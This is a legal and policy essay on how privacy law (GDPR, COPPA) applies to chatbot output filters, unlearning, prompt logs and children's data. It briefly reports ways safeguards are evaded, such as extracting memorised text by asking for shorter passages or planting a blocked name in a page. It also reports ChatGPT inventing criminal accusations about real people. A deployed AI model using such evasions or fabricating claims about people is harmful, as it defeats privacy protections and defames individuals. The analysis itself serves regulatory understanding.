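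Some lawyers do not accept cost as a defense. Grasshoff and colleagues cite an argument by Juliussen and colleagues that only full retraining is proven to guarantee removal, so people can demand it under Article 17. Taken literally, this would let one person force a company to rebuild its whole model. The CNIL's approach seems more workable, particularly because developers replace their models so often. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and it told the Canadian regulators that it had not built its current models on either. When a developer is training a new model from scratch anyway, leaving out pages it has already found adds little to the cost. A developer that keeps handling every request by filtering, even when it trains new models, therefore has a much weaker argument about cost.

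The CNIL also requires the developer to demonstrate that its filter is effective and that users cannot circumvent it. Few filters could meet this condition if it required that no attack ever succeed. Ahmed and colleagues got past commercial safeguards by asking for shorter passages or leaving out citation data. An authority might accept proof that no known method works without unreasonable effort, but it would need more than the company's own claims. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been 98% and 100% effective at withholding private or sensitive information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that OpenAI had not corroborated these figures and had no measure of whether the models would disclose opinions or rumors about people.

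The filter also has to run everywhere the model does. The CNIL expects the developer to give its customers the means to apply the filter and to supply the new version of the model after retraining, if necessary under a contract that requires them to use it. This works for companies the developer knows, but Grasshoff and colleagues describe how other companies adapt a model and pass it on until nobody can trace all the versions that contain the father's data. Neither the father nor the developer would then know which companies to contact.

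### The names ChatGPT would not write

A developer that chooses a filter still has to decide what the filter should look for. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found that other names had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said had gone to prison for bribery; Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented an accusation of sexual harassment; and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's Garante. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write that name again.

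The episode illustrates the CNIL's concern that a blocklist can reveal who has objected. Anyone could try names one at a time and treat each error message as a sign that the person had probably complained. Hood and Turley had already made their complaints public, so the errors revealed little new about them. But if the chatbot failed whenever it reached the father's name, a curious neighbor might conclude that he had something to hide. Encrypting the list would not prevent this, because the neighbor needs only the chatbot's answers. The CNIL therefore asks developers to secure the list and to assess whether the filter makes membership inference easier.

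Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. A schoolteacher named Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to draft a letter signed with his name. A website owner could have stopped ChatGPT from summarising a page by hiding a blocked name in it.

General rules avoid much of this. If the chatbot masks every private person's home address, the neighbor learns nothing about the father from his missing address. But such a rule misses any address its detector fails to recognise, and it alters more harmless answers. A developer can make a blocklist less revealing by blocking only the combination of the father's name and address, and having the chatbot give the same reply it gives about people it has no information on.

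OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block individual details about a public figure and leave other information available. It also agreed to test a general rule that its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives, even if they appear on a current web page.

### The ICO's doubts

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and in 2024 the ICO consulted on how it should apply to generative AI. The part on individual rights drew 28 responses from organisations. Most developers and industry groups argued that retraining was impractical or impossible and that companies should handle erasure and correction at the application level, mainly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that users can easily get around filters and that a model is unlawful if its developer cannot honour people's rights. Privacy International's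 *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* called filters "inherently unreliable" because they cannot cover every case.

In its conclusions, the ICO said that filters "may not be sufficient", since the data stays in the model. It expects developers to be able to fulfil requests about the training data, and about the model itself if it contains personal data. It complained that the industry had not given it clear, verifiable evidence of any practical way to do this. It warned that a company's processing may be unlawful if it lacks effective tools for fulfilling these requests.

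The ICO and the CNIL agree about what a filter does to the weights, but they differ on whether a filter is enough when the developer can afford nothing better. The CNIL accepts a robust filter in that case, while the ICO offers no such assurance. However, the ICO does recognise that the right to erasure is not absolute. If the developer's legitimate interest overrides the father's objection, the developer need not erase his data, and a filter would give him more than the right to erasure requires.

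### Correcting false statements

Suppose the chatbot had falsely said that the father was convicted of stealing from the sports club. If he asks for a correction, a filter can suppress the false statement, but a user who asks about him still won't learn that he has no criminal record.

Blocking all output about a private person may be enough, but this is less satisfactory for someone whom people have good reason to ask about. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) announced a complaint to the Austrian data protection authority about such a case. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure, who Fortune (2024) reported was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed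 what data it held about him or where it came from.

The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement, and OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply that noyb considered incomplete. The case then went to the Irish authority, which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending about 19 months after the filing.

OpenAI can now block one detail about a public figure, so it no longer has to block everything about a person to suppress a wrong birth date. It also told the Canadian regulators that it can respond to a correction request by prompting the model to search the web when someone asks about that person and to use what it finds. This can replace a false statement with a true one, which a filter cannot do. It works best for people who have many accurate web pages about them. There is probably no page stating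 that the father never stole from his club, and the model could still repeat the accusation when it answers without searching.

A second complaint concerned a much more harmful falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but his home town and his three sons were real. noyb (2025) says OpenAI answered his complaint with a template. noyb asked Norway's authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

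OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case, according to The Decoder. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to reproduce the story, and it noted that without the full chat history nobody could tell whether earlier prompts had influenced the answer. noyb said ChatGPT's memory of past chats had been off. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that ChatGPT no longer produced the story and that noyb attributed this to web search. If noyb is right, the false answer disappeared without anyone correcting the model.

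noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model and that Norway should therefore decide the case. The Irish authority took it over anyway in June 2025. noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it, so neither complaint has yet produced a ruling on whether blocking is enough.

Some invented statements may fall outside the GDPR. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether a statement appears factual or fictional. A bedtime story about a treasurer who happens to share the father's name would probably not be covered. Holmen's case is much more clearly covered, because ChatGPT presented the murders as fact in answer to a question about him.

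The best argument for filters in such cases is that there may be nothing to erase until the model generates the false data, which is when a filter acts. Nobody wrote that Holmen killed his sons, so the story was probably not in the training data, and retraining on the same pages without his name might not stop the model from inventing another. However, a filter would have to recognise every accusation the model might invent. A rule against linking Holmen's name with any crime would be simpler, but it would also block accurate reports about other people with that name.

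According to the ICO, a developer can refuse to erase personal data if it has an overriding legitimate interest, but it cannot use that interest to refuse a correction when the person has evidence that the data is wrong.

### The comparison with search engines

The closest legal precedent for an output filter comes from search engines. In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that Google was itself a controller. It could therefore have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the pages lawfully and kept them online. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google received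 3.2 million removal requests between 2014 and 2019.

A developer can argue that if a search engine may comply by suppressing results, a chatbot should be able to comply by filtering its outputs. Much of the harm to the father comes from how easily a stranger can connect his name to his address, and both suppressing results and filtering outputs break that connection. Google also does not have to delete its own copy of the page, and can still show it in response to other searches.

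But the newspaper had its own legal grounds for keeping the notices, and Google had grounds for listing them under other searches. The developer also needs a legal basis for keeping the father's address in its weights. The comparison therefore mainly helps a developer that trained its model lawfully and only has to limit how people find the data.

| | Search delisting | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
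| What remains | The original page, on someone else's website | Data in the developer's own weights |
| What triggers the remedy | A search for the person's name | Text that the detector recognises |
| Ways around it | Other search terms, or a visit to the page | Rephrased prompts, or access to the weights |
| Effect on people with the same name | Only the listed links disappear from their results | The chatbot may refuse to write about them |
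| How to check it | Repeat the search | Try many prompts, without certainty |

The comparison with search engines is weakest for false statements. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada observed that search engines, at least until recently, only helped people find existing information, while ChatGPT can create plausible but false content. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that someone who wants a search engine to remove links to false information must provide reasonable evidence that it is manifestly inaccurate. The search engine can compare that evidence with the linked page. When a chatbot invents a conviction, there is no page to compare the evidence with, and the wording may change with every answer.

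In August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Heute's *EU greift durch* (2026). ChatGPT therefore faces stricter duties under that act, but the classification does not determine whether suppressing an answer satisfies the GDPR.

The Court took a stricter approach in *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025. An unknown person had posted a false advertisement for sexual services by a woman on a Romanian online marketplace, with her photographs and phone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was a controller and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. The operator then had to check whether the advertiser was the person whose sensitive data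 appeared in the advertisement and, if not, refuse to publish it unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied.

Under *Google Spain*, a company can wait for a request before it acts, but *Russmedia* requires it to check in advance. An output filter could perform part of that check, so the judgment could make filtering sensitive data a duty rather than an optional remedy. However, neither case involved a chatbot, and a private answer to one user reaches fewer people than a public advertisement. A filter may also detect that an answer mentions the father's heart operation, but it cannot determine whether he has consented.

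### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen data from a trained model without fully retraining it. Exact methods guarantee a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights to reduce the data's influence, which takes much less computation but may leave traces.

Certified unlearning puts a number on how close the result comes to retraining, with a guarantee of the same form as the one for differentially private training. In the definition that Lin and colleagues use, for any set *H* of possible models,

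P(unlearned model is in H) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in H) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. The retrained model is one that the developer trains without the deleted data. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two apart. If both are zero, no test can distinguish them.

Stricter removal makes the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues use a bound on the model's error that is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data that the developer deletes. Deleting twice as much data quadruples the bound, and halving ε, which makes removal stricter, doubles it. One father's pages are a tiny share of a web-sized dataset, so by this formula his request alone would barely reduce accuracy, while thousands of requests together could reduce it much more. The formula assumes that the training error is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Large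 language models do not meet that assumption, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

An outsider also can't observe ε. An auditor can search a database to confirm that a record is gone, but can test a model only statistically. Lin and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to unlearn less than they promise, because thorough unlearning makes their product worse and users can't check. In their economic model, the auditor and the company both do better when the auditor announces its inspection policy in advance. Grasshoff and colleagues report that there is no standard way to verify unlearning yet.

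Tests on language models give good reason to be cautious about approximate methods. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), examined methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine step that makes a model cheaper to run. The methods had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the change. A developer could therefore test its model, find the father's address gone, and then bring it back by compressing the model for release.

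Unlearning can expose the data it is supposed to remove. Grasshoff and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model's answers before and after unlearning, and some of these reconstructed the deleted data with high confidence. The change also draws attention to the person who requested the deletion, as a conspicuous blocklist does. Heavy unlearning can also reduce the model's overall performance or make it less accurate for some groups of people.

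OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" its models was not currently feasible. It handles deletion requests by blocking the person's data from its models' answers and filtering it out of future training. The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to delete their data, partly because it takes these steps only if it can verify that the data relates uniquely to the person making the request.

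Cooper and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), argue that people use "unlearning" for two goals, removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. UCD adjusts token probabilities but not the main model's weights, so it is a form of suppression and would not satisfy a legal duty to remove data from the weights.

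Retraining the model without the club's page may not keep the father's personal data out of the chatbot's answers. The model may still infer a fact about him from other pages, or make one up. If the chatbot can search the web, it can still find his address on the club's website. The father would then need the club to take down the page, or the chatbot's operator to filter the answer.

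## Prompts, logs and other data the provider receives

The daughter supplies her data directly, while her father's reached the model through web pages that a developer copied. When she types her name, her school and the fact that she has asthma, at least two companies usually receive this information before the model has produced any output for a filter to check.

### What happens to a prompt

The homework company's server adds its own instructions to the girl's message and sends both to the model's host. The model retains nothing between requests, so the service has to resend the earlier conversation with every new message. If the homework company does this and the girl mentions her asthma in the first of ten messages, the host receives that detail ten times.

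The table lists what may happen to her message before she sees an answer or afterward. Few services do all of these things.

| Step | What happens | Main GDPR duties | What remains after a filter redacts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The homework company sends her message to the host | Security, a contract with the host, rules on transfers abroad | Both companies have her message |
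| Storage | Servers write it to logs, caches and backups | Storage limits, security | The stored copies |
| Safety scanning | A classifier checks it for danger or misuse | Legal basis, exception for health data | The score and any flag |
| Human review | Staff or contractors read flagged or sampled chats | Minimisation, confidentiality | What the reviewers have read and noted |
| Memory | The service saves "has asthma" for later chats | Purpose limits, accuracy, erasure | The saved note |
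| Retrieval store | The service indexes an essay she uploads, so the model can look up passages | Storage limits, security | The essay and its index |
| Tool call | The model sends a search query with her details to another company | Legal basis, minimisation, possibly another contract | The query in that company's records |
| Training | A developer adds her chat to a training set | Separate purpose, legal basis | The training set and perhaps the weights |

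If the host is a processor, its contract under Article 28 of the GDPR must require it to keep the data confidential and delete or return it when the service ends. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* recommends limiting the host's access to what the service needs. It also warns that a company using a commercial model may struggle to change how long the provider keeps data. A small homework company will probably have to accept the host's standard terms or find another host.

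If the host is outside the EU, the rules on international transfers apply too. Unless the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately, the companies need a safeguard such as Commission-approved standard contract clauses. The girl's message crosses the border before the model starts to answer, so redacting the reply can't fix an unlawful transfer.

Memory features can use a child's data long after she typed it. If the service has saved a note about her asthma, it can add the note to a later prompt about sports day. A filter could remove the word "asthma" from every answer while the note continued to influence the advice.

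Tool calls are a partial exception, because the model writes the search query itself. An operator could place a filter between the model and the search company to remove the girl's name from the query. A filter that checks only the final answer runs too late to do this.

### Records that filters create

An output filter can increase the amount of data stored. It has to read the unredacted draft, and the operator may log that draft with the edited answer, the detector's label and score, and a reviewer's decision. If the filter blocks an answer that mentions the girl's asthma, the log may contain an entry labelled "health data". A thief or a curious employee could find that entry far more easily than a passing remark in a long conversation.

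Providers can also keep these records longer than ordinary chats. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. If its safety classifiers had flagged a chat, it could keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Those classifiers look for misuse rather than personal data, but an operator of a privacy filter has similar reasons to keep what the filter flags.

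An operator could run the filter without storing any text and record only how often it acted. The operator would then know how many alarms the filter had raised, but not how many leaks it had missed, because those are in the answers it let through. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day, a filter with 95% recall missed 50 leaks a day, or about one in every 200,000 answers it passed. Staff who checked passed answers at random would have to read about 20 million to find 100 leaks.

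The duty to prove compliance gives the operator a reason to keep large logs, while minimisation and storage limits require it to keep as little as possible. The operator can reduce this conflict by testing the filter on invented personal data instead of real chats. But invented data may be easier to filter, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter did much better on OpenAI's own synthetic text than in most outside tests. The operator can also keep a small random sample of real chats for a few days, have staff label it, and then delete the text and keep only the totals. Such a sample would probably reveal common errors but miss rare ones.

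### How long providers keep prompts

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the company's retention periods, all of which can be extended when the law requires it.

| Service | How long OpenAI keeps chats |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Each user decides; up to 30 days after deletion |
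| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; up to 30 days after deletion |
| API, the connection for companies that build on OpenAI's models | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; the customer controls other stored content |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI does not log prompts or answers |

A consumer's 30 days begin only when she deletes the chat, so OpenAI may indefinitely keep a chat she forgets to delete. The homework company would use the API, where the 30 days run automatically. These periods cover only OpenAI's copy. If the homework company keeps its own log for five years, zero retention at OpenAI does not shorten that.

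A provider may keep chats for much longer if the user lets it train on them. Anthropic's 2025 terms allowed it to keep a consumer's chats for up to five years with that permission. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app let it keep chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them from her history. OpenAI says it lets consumers choose whether it trains on their chats, and that it does not train on business customers' data by default.

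### The March 2023 breach

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's chats. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the first message of a new chat may also have appeared in another user's history. The same fault may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, including names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards.

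The cause was a bug in a widely used software library. OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, which its servers reached through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive another person's data. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the data was of the expected type and the server displayed it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

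The model did not generate the exposed data, so an output filter would not have checked it. Even a filter on the whole website would have had trouble detecting the exposure, because an account page is supposed to show a name and an email address, and the fault was that the wrong person received them.

OpenAI responded by searching its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users, and by combining several sources of data to identify the people affected. It then improved its logging. A provider that kept no records would find it harder to tell people that a breach had exposed their data.

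The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rules on reporting the breach. According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga doubt that Ireland can act on the breach either. The 72-hour deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish company.

### The order to keep deleted chats

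The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles, and other publishers later joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their work. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted.

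OpenAI's later responses did not say whether it would do so. On 13 May 2025, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom there was nothing to preserve.

EFF, an American digital rights group, called the order badly misguided because it overrode a right to deletion that the EU and 19 US states protect. Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a legal basis for keeping data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. An American court's order does not qualify, so OpenAI would have needed another legal basis to keep its European users' deleted chats.

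OpenAI's duty under the order ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because of the publishers' demands. It also said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers then asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), this was a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later refused to hand over the whole sample and wanted to provide only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed.

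In its objection, OpenAI (2025) described the chats as private and cited a law review article by Paul Ohm on the "surprising failure of anonymization". Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* that district judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of the people in an earlier wiretapping case, because the users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business.

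On this reasoning, a provider's retention practices weaken its later claim that the chats are too private to disclose. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a similar criticism in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). He said a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data, and that minimisation includes not keeping data longer than necessary.

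The case also tested redaction on an unusually large scale. In a motion against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves, say that OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI had added extra layers of redaction to its usual tool and described the result as "intentionally robust". It delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, but the publishers complain that this still hides some of their own names and web domains. Heavier redaction protects users better, but it can also remove text the recipient needs.

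### Chats from before the copyright filter

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the chats came from the period before OpenAI introduced a filter against reciting books and news articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the chats as anonymous and recently discovered, and said that privacy safeguards still had to be negotiated.

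According to the News Plaintiffs, most of these chats came from Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI project that also built a filter against copying. They say the project's staff had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023 and removed personal details from them. The public version of the motion blacks out what the staff used the chats for. If the staff used them to develop or test the filter, that work created an additional store of users' messages, which a court later ordered OpenAI to hand over.

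On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that it falsely said it could not search its logs and that it deleted billions of chats. They also allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace about 5% of the 20 million chats in the sample. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) reports that Wang then asked both sides to propose a schedule for further briefs.

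OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company has complied with the order for 20 million chats and limits how the publishers can copy or print them. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main copyright dispute was still undecided on 2 November, when the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment ruling.

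### Removing details before they leave the device

An input filter can reduce the data used in all later steps, but its effect depends on where it runs. If it runs on the host's server, the host has already received the girl's name. If it runs on the homework company's server, it can keep her name from the host but not from the company. Only a filter on her own device can keep her name from both.

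Such a filter can replace her name with a marker such as "PERSON_1" and send the rest. The program on her device then puts the real name back into the answer. This works well for a letter or a story, because the model can usually write it without the person's name. Masking her school probably won't make the answer worse either if she is asking how lungs work.

Her asthma, however, matters if she asks whether she can safely do a class experiment that involves running up stairs. Minimisation allows the prompt to include a detail that the answer depends on, though the company still needs an exception for health data.

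Input filters mostly use the same detectors as output filters and miss the same kinds of items. Their misses can do more harm, because a provider can link all the messages from one account. If the girl gives her name in ten messages and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching it in each, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one. A single miss lets the provider connect her name to every other message in the account, including those in which the filter masked it.

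In *PAPILLON* (2024), Li and colleagues tested a system in which a small model on the user's own machine rewrites each request to remove personal data, sends it to a stronger commercial model and uses the reply to write the final answer. On real chatbot requests that contained personal data, the best version let 7.5% of that data reach the commercial provider and kept answer quality high for 85.5% of requests. Local models have improved since then, so a current version would probably do better.

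### Storing less and running models locally

Under zero retention, the host still receives and processes the girl's message, so it needs a contract, adequate security and a lawful transfer. But once the host has answered, there is no stored prompt for a thief to steal, an employee to read or a court to demand. The May 2025 order is good evidence for this, since it covered chats that users had deleted but not prompts that OpenAI had never stored.

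A host that keeps no logs would struggle to investigate a complaint that the chatbot had told a child to stop eating, or to find out how an attacker got past its filter. Keeping logs for a short period, such as 30 days, leaves time for these investigations and limits how much a breach can expose. The approach works only if deletion also covers backups, flagged chats and copies that staff have made for testing.

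If a model runs on the girl's own device and the program sends nothing out, no company receives her prompt, and there is no processor or transfer to regulate. But the model has to be small enough for her laptop or phone, and it will usually give weaker answers than a large hosted one. A web search would still send her query to someone else.

The homework company could instead run an open model on its own servers, as *Data Protection and Large Language Models* suggests for companies that want to keep data under their control. The girl's messages would then stay with one company instead of two. But holding the model's weights could make the company responsible for any data about her father in them, and it would need the expertise to secure the model and maintain its safeguards.

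### What a prompt reveals without names

Even a perfect detector of names and numbers would miss other clues about the writer. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) shows that language models can infer personal details from such clues. In one example, a comment mentions waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. A model can work out the city even though the comment names no place.

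"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested whether models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments in 520 real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was correct in about 85% of cases, and the right answer was among its first three guesses in about 95%. Using the models cost roughly a hundredth as much as using people and took a 240th of the time. Commercial tools that mask personal data did not prevent the inferences, because many of the clues were ordinary words. People may write more about themselves on Reddit than in a homework chat, but they also tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

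Later work went from guessing traits to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts with other profiles of the same person. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Walia and colleagues similarly found that a model could still partly predict race from police reports without names or skin color.

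These results make it more likely that a log with the names removed is still personal data, because language models have made it much cheaper to identify people. The stricter rules on sensitive ("special category") data can also apply to information that is only inferred. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the published name of someone's partner can be special category data because it can indirectly reveal sexual orientation. A chat in which the girl mentions her blue inhaler and missing PE in the pollen season may therefore be health data even if she never writes "asthma".

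If a user mentions her inhaler, an output filter could stop the chatbot from telling her that she probably has asthma. The provider would still have her message, and anyone with access to the log could run another model on it and draw the same conclusion.

A better input filter would look for what a reader could infer from the text instead of for specific items. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab and colleagues had one model guess the writer's traits and another rewrite the text to remove the clues, repeating both steps several times. The method protected privacy better than commercial masking tools and kept the text more useful. It can replace "hook turn" with "a slow intersection", which is fine for a complaint about commuting but useless if the user wants to know how to make the turn. The rewriting also has to happen on the user's device, because a hosted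 service would receive the original text.

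## Children's data and parental consent

The girl with the homework question is ten, so in the United States a parent must agree before the company collects any personal information from her. An output filter runs only after that information has been collected.

### Which services need consent

A service directed to children must generally treat all its users as children, while other services must comply only once they have actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC considers its subject matter, characters, music, language and advertising, along with evidence about who uses it. The rule's current text on eCFR also includes marketing plans and user reviews. A homework chatbot with a cartoon owl and exercises for fourth graders almost certainly qualifies, but a general chatbot that is good at homework probably doesn't.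 A "mixed audience" service, which appeals to children but mainly targets someone else, may ask each visitor's age first and apply COPPA only to those under 13, provided the form doesn't suggest an age or encourage lying.

The company that hosts the model may also be covered. The rule treats a service as directed to children if it knows it is collecting personal information directly from users of a child-directed service. The host could meet this condition if the girl's app connects directly to it. If the homework company's server relays her messages, the host looks more like a service provider, and the homework company is responsible for what the host collects on its behalf.

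Actual knowledge is harder to determine for a general chatbot, because children tell chatbots their ages in passing. Under FTC guidance written for older services, a company may gain actual knowledge when a child announces her age and the company monitors posts, or when a responsible employee sees the message. Chatbot software processes every message, but usually no employee reads it. A company could argue that it knows no more about "I'm ten" than a phone company knows about a call, but the service uses the sentence to write its answer, which weakens that argument. The argument becomes very hard to make if a safety filter labels the conversation "user probably under 13" and the company stores the label. A filter installed to protect children can therefore create the knowledge that makes COPPA apply. *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks* (Brandenburg and Vandris,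 2026) advises companies to evaluate whether they have such knowledge.

### Consent comes before the first message

Before a child types anything personal, the company must send the child's parent a direct notice explaining what information it will collect, how it will use it and who else will receive it. The notice must also explain that the company will collect nothing without the parent's consent.

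The parent must then consent in a way that gives reasonable assurance that the person is the parent. The rule accepts, among other methods:

- a signed form;
- a card payment that triggers a notice to the account holder;
- a call with trained staff, by phone or video;
- a government ID checked against a database, or photo ID compared with a picture of the parent's face;
- an email or text message with a further confirmation step, if the company does not disclose the child's information to others.

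Suppose the company skips all this. When the girl presses "send", the server receives her name and school, and the company has collected personal information without consent. A few seconds later, the model drafts an answer that repeats her name and mentions her asthma. The output filter removes both before she sees the reply, but the company has already broken the rule. Deleting her message that evening would limit the damage, but it would not supply the missing consent.

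The rule has some narrow exceptions to prior consent. A company may collect a parent's email address to ask for consent. It may collect a persistent identifier, such as a device number, if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to run the service. It may also record a child's voice to answer a specific request, as long as it collects no other personal information, uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately. The girl could therefore ask a voice chatbot how lungs work without a parent's permission. If she gave her name in the recording, the exception would probably not apply. There is no equivalent exception for typed messages.

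An input filter on the child's own device could do more, because the company would never receive the details the filter removes. A chatbot that had no accounts, used a good filter and collected only a device number to run the service might not need consent at all. But if the filter missed a name, the company would be collecting it without consent, and the rule doesn't excuse misses once a filter catches a certain share of personal details. The FTC would presumably be less concerned about a rare miss than about a company that made no attempt to remove those details.

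FTC guidance has long let a school consent on parents' behalf when the company uses the data only for education. The agency proposed adding this exception to the rule but left it out of the 2025 amendments. If the girl's teacher assigned the chatbot, the homework company might not need to contact her parents itself.

### Review, deletion, retention and security

A parent can review the girl's data, have it deleted, and refuse any further use of it. If the parent refuses, the company may end the service for that child. Some of the data may be about her father. If she mentions his heart operation in a chat linked to her name, COPPA covers the remark.

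The rule defines "delete" as removing information so that it is no longer kept in retrievable form and cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business. A company that trained a model on a child's messages could argue that its filter meets the second condition, because no ordinary user will ever get the child's name out of the model. But the company must also meet the first condition, and if someone can extract the name from the weights by other means, the company is still keeping it in retrievable form. No court appears to have decided whether a filter meets this definition.

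An output filter fits COPPA's security requirements better than its other requirements. The operator must have a written security program, put someone in charge of it, assess risks at least once a year, adopt safeguards against those risks, and test the safeguards regularly. It must also get written assurances from the host before letting the host handle the girl's data. A chatbot with a memory feature carries an obvious risk of telling one child what another child wrote. A filter is a sensible safeguard against this, and because the operator must test its safeguards, it has to find out how much the filter misses.

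The 2025 amendments tightened the rules on retention. A company may keep a child's information only as long as the specific purpose reasonably requires, and never indefinitely. Its online notice must include a written retention policy that gives the purposes, the business need and a timeframe for deletion. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the FTC's warning that operators who fail to delete data as required will be liable. If a company promises deletion after 30 days but keeps flagged chats for two years, its published policy is evidence against it.

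### Training on children's messages

The amended rule also requires companies to let parents consent to the collection and use of a child's data without consenting to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says in its commentary on the rule that disclosing children's information to train or develop AI is not integral. According to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025), such a disclosure needs separate, verifiable consent.

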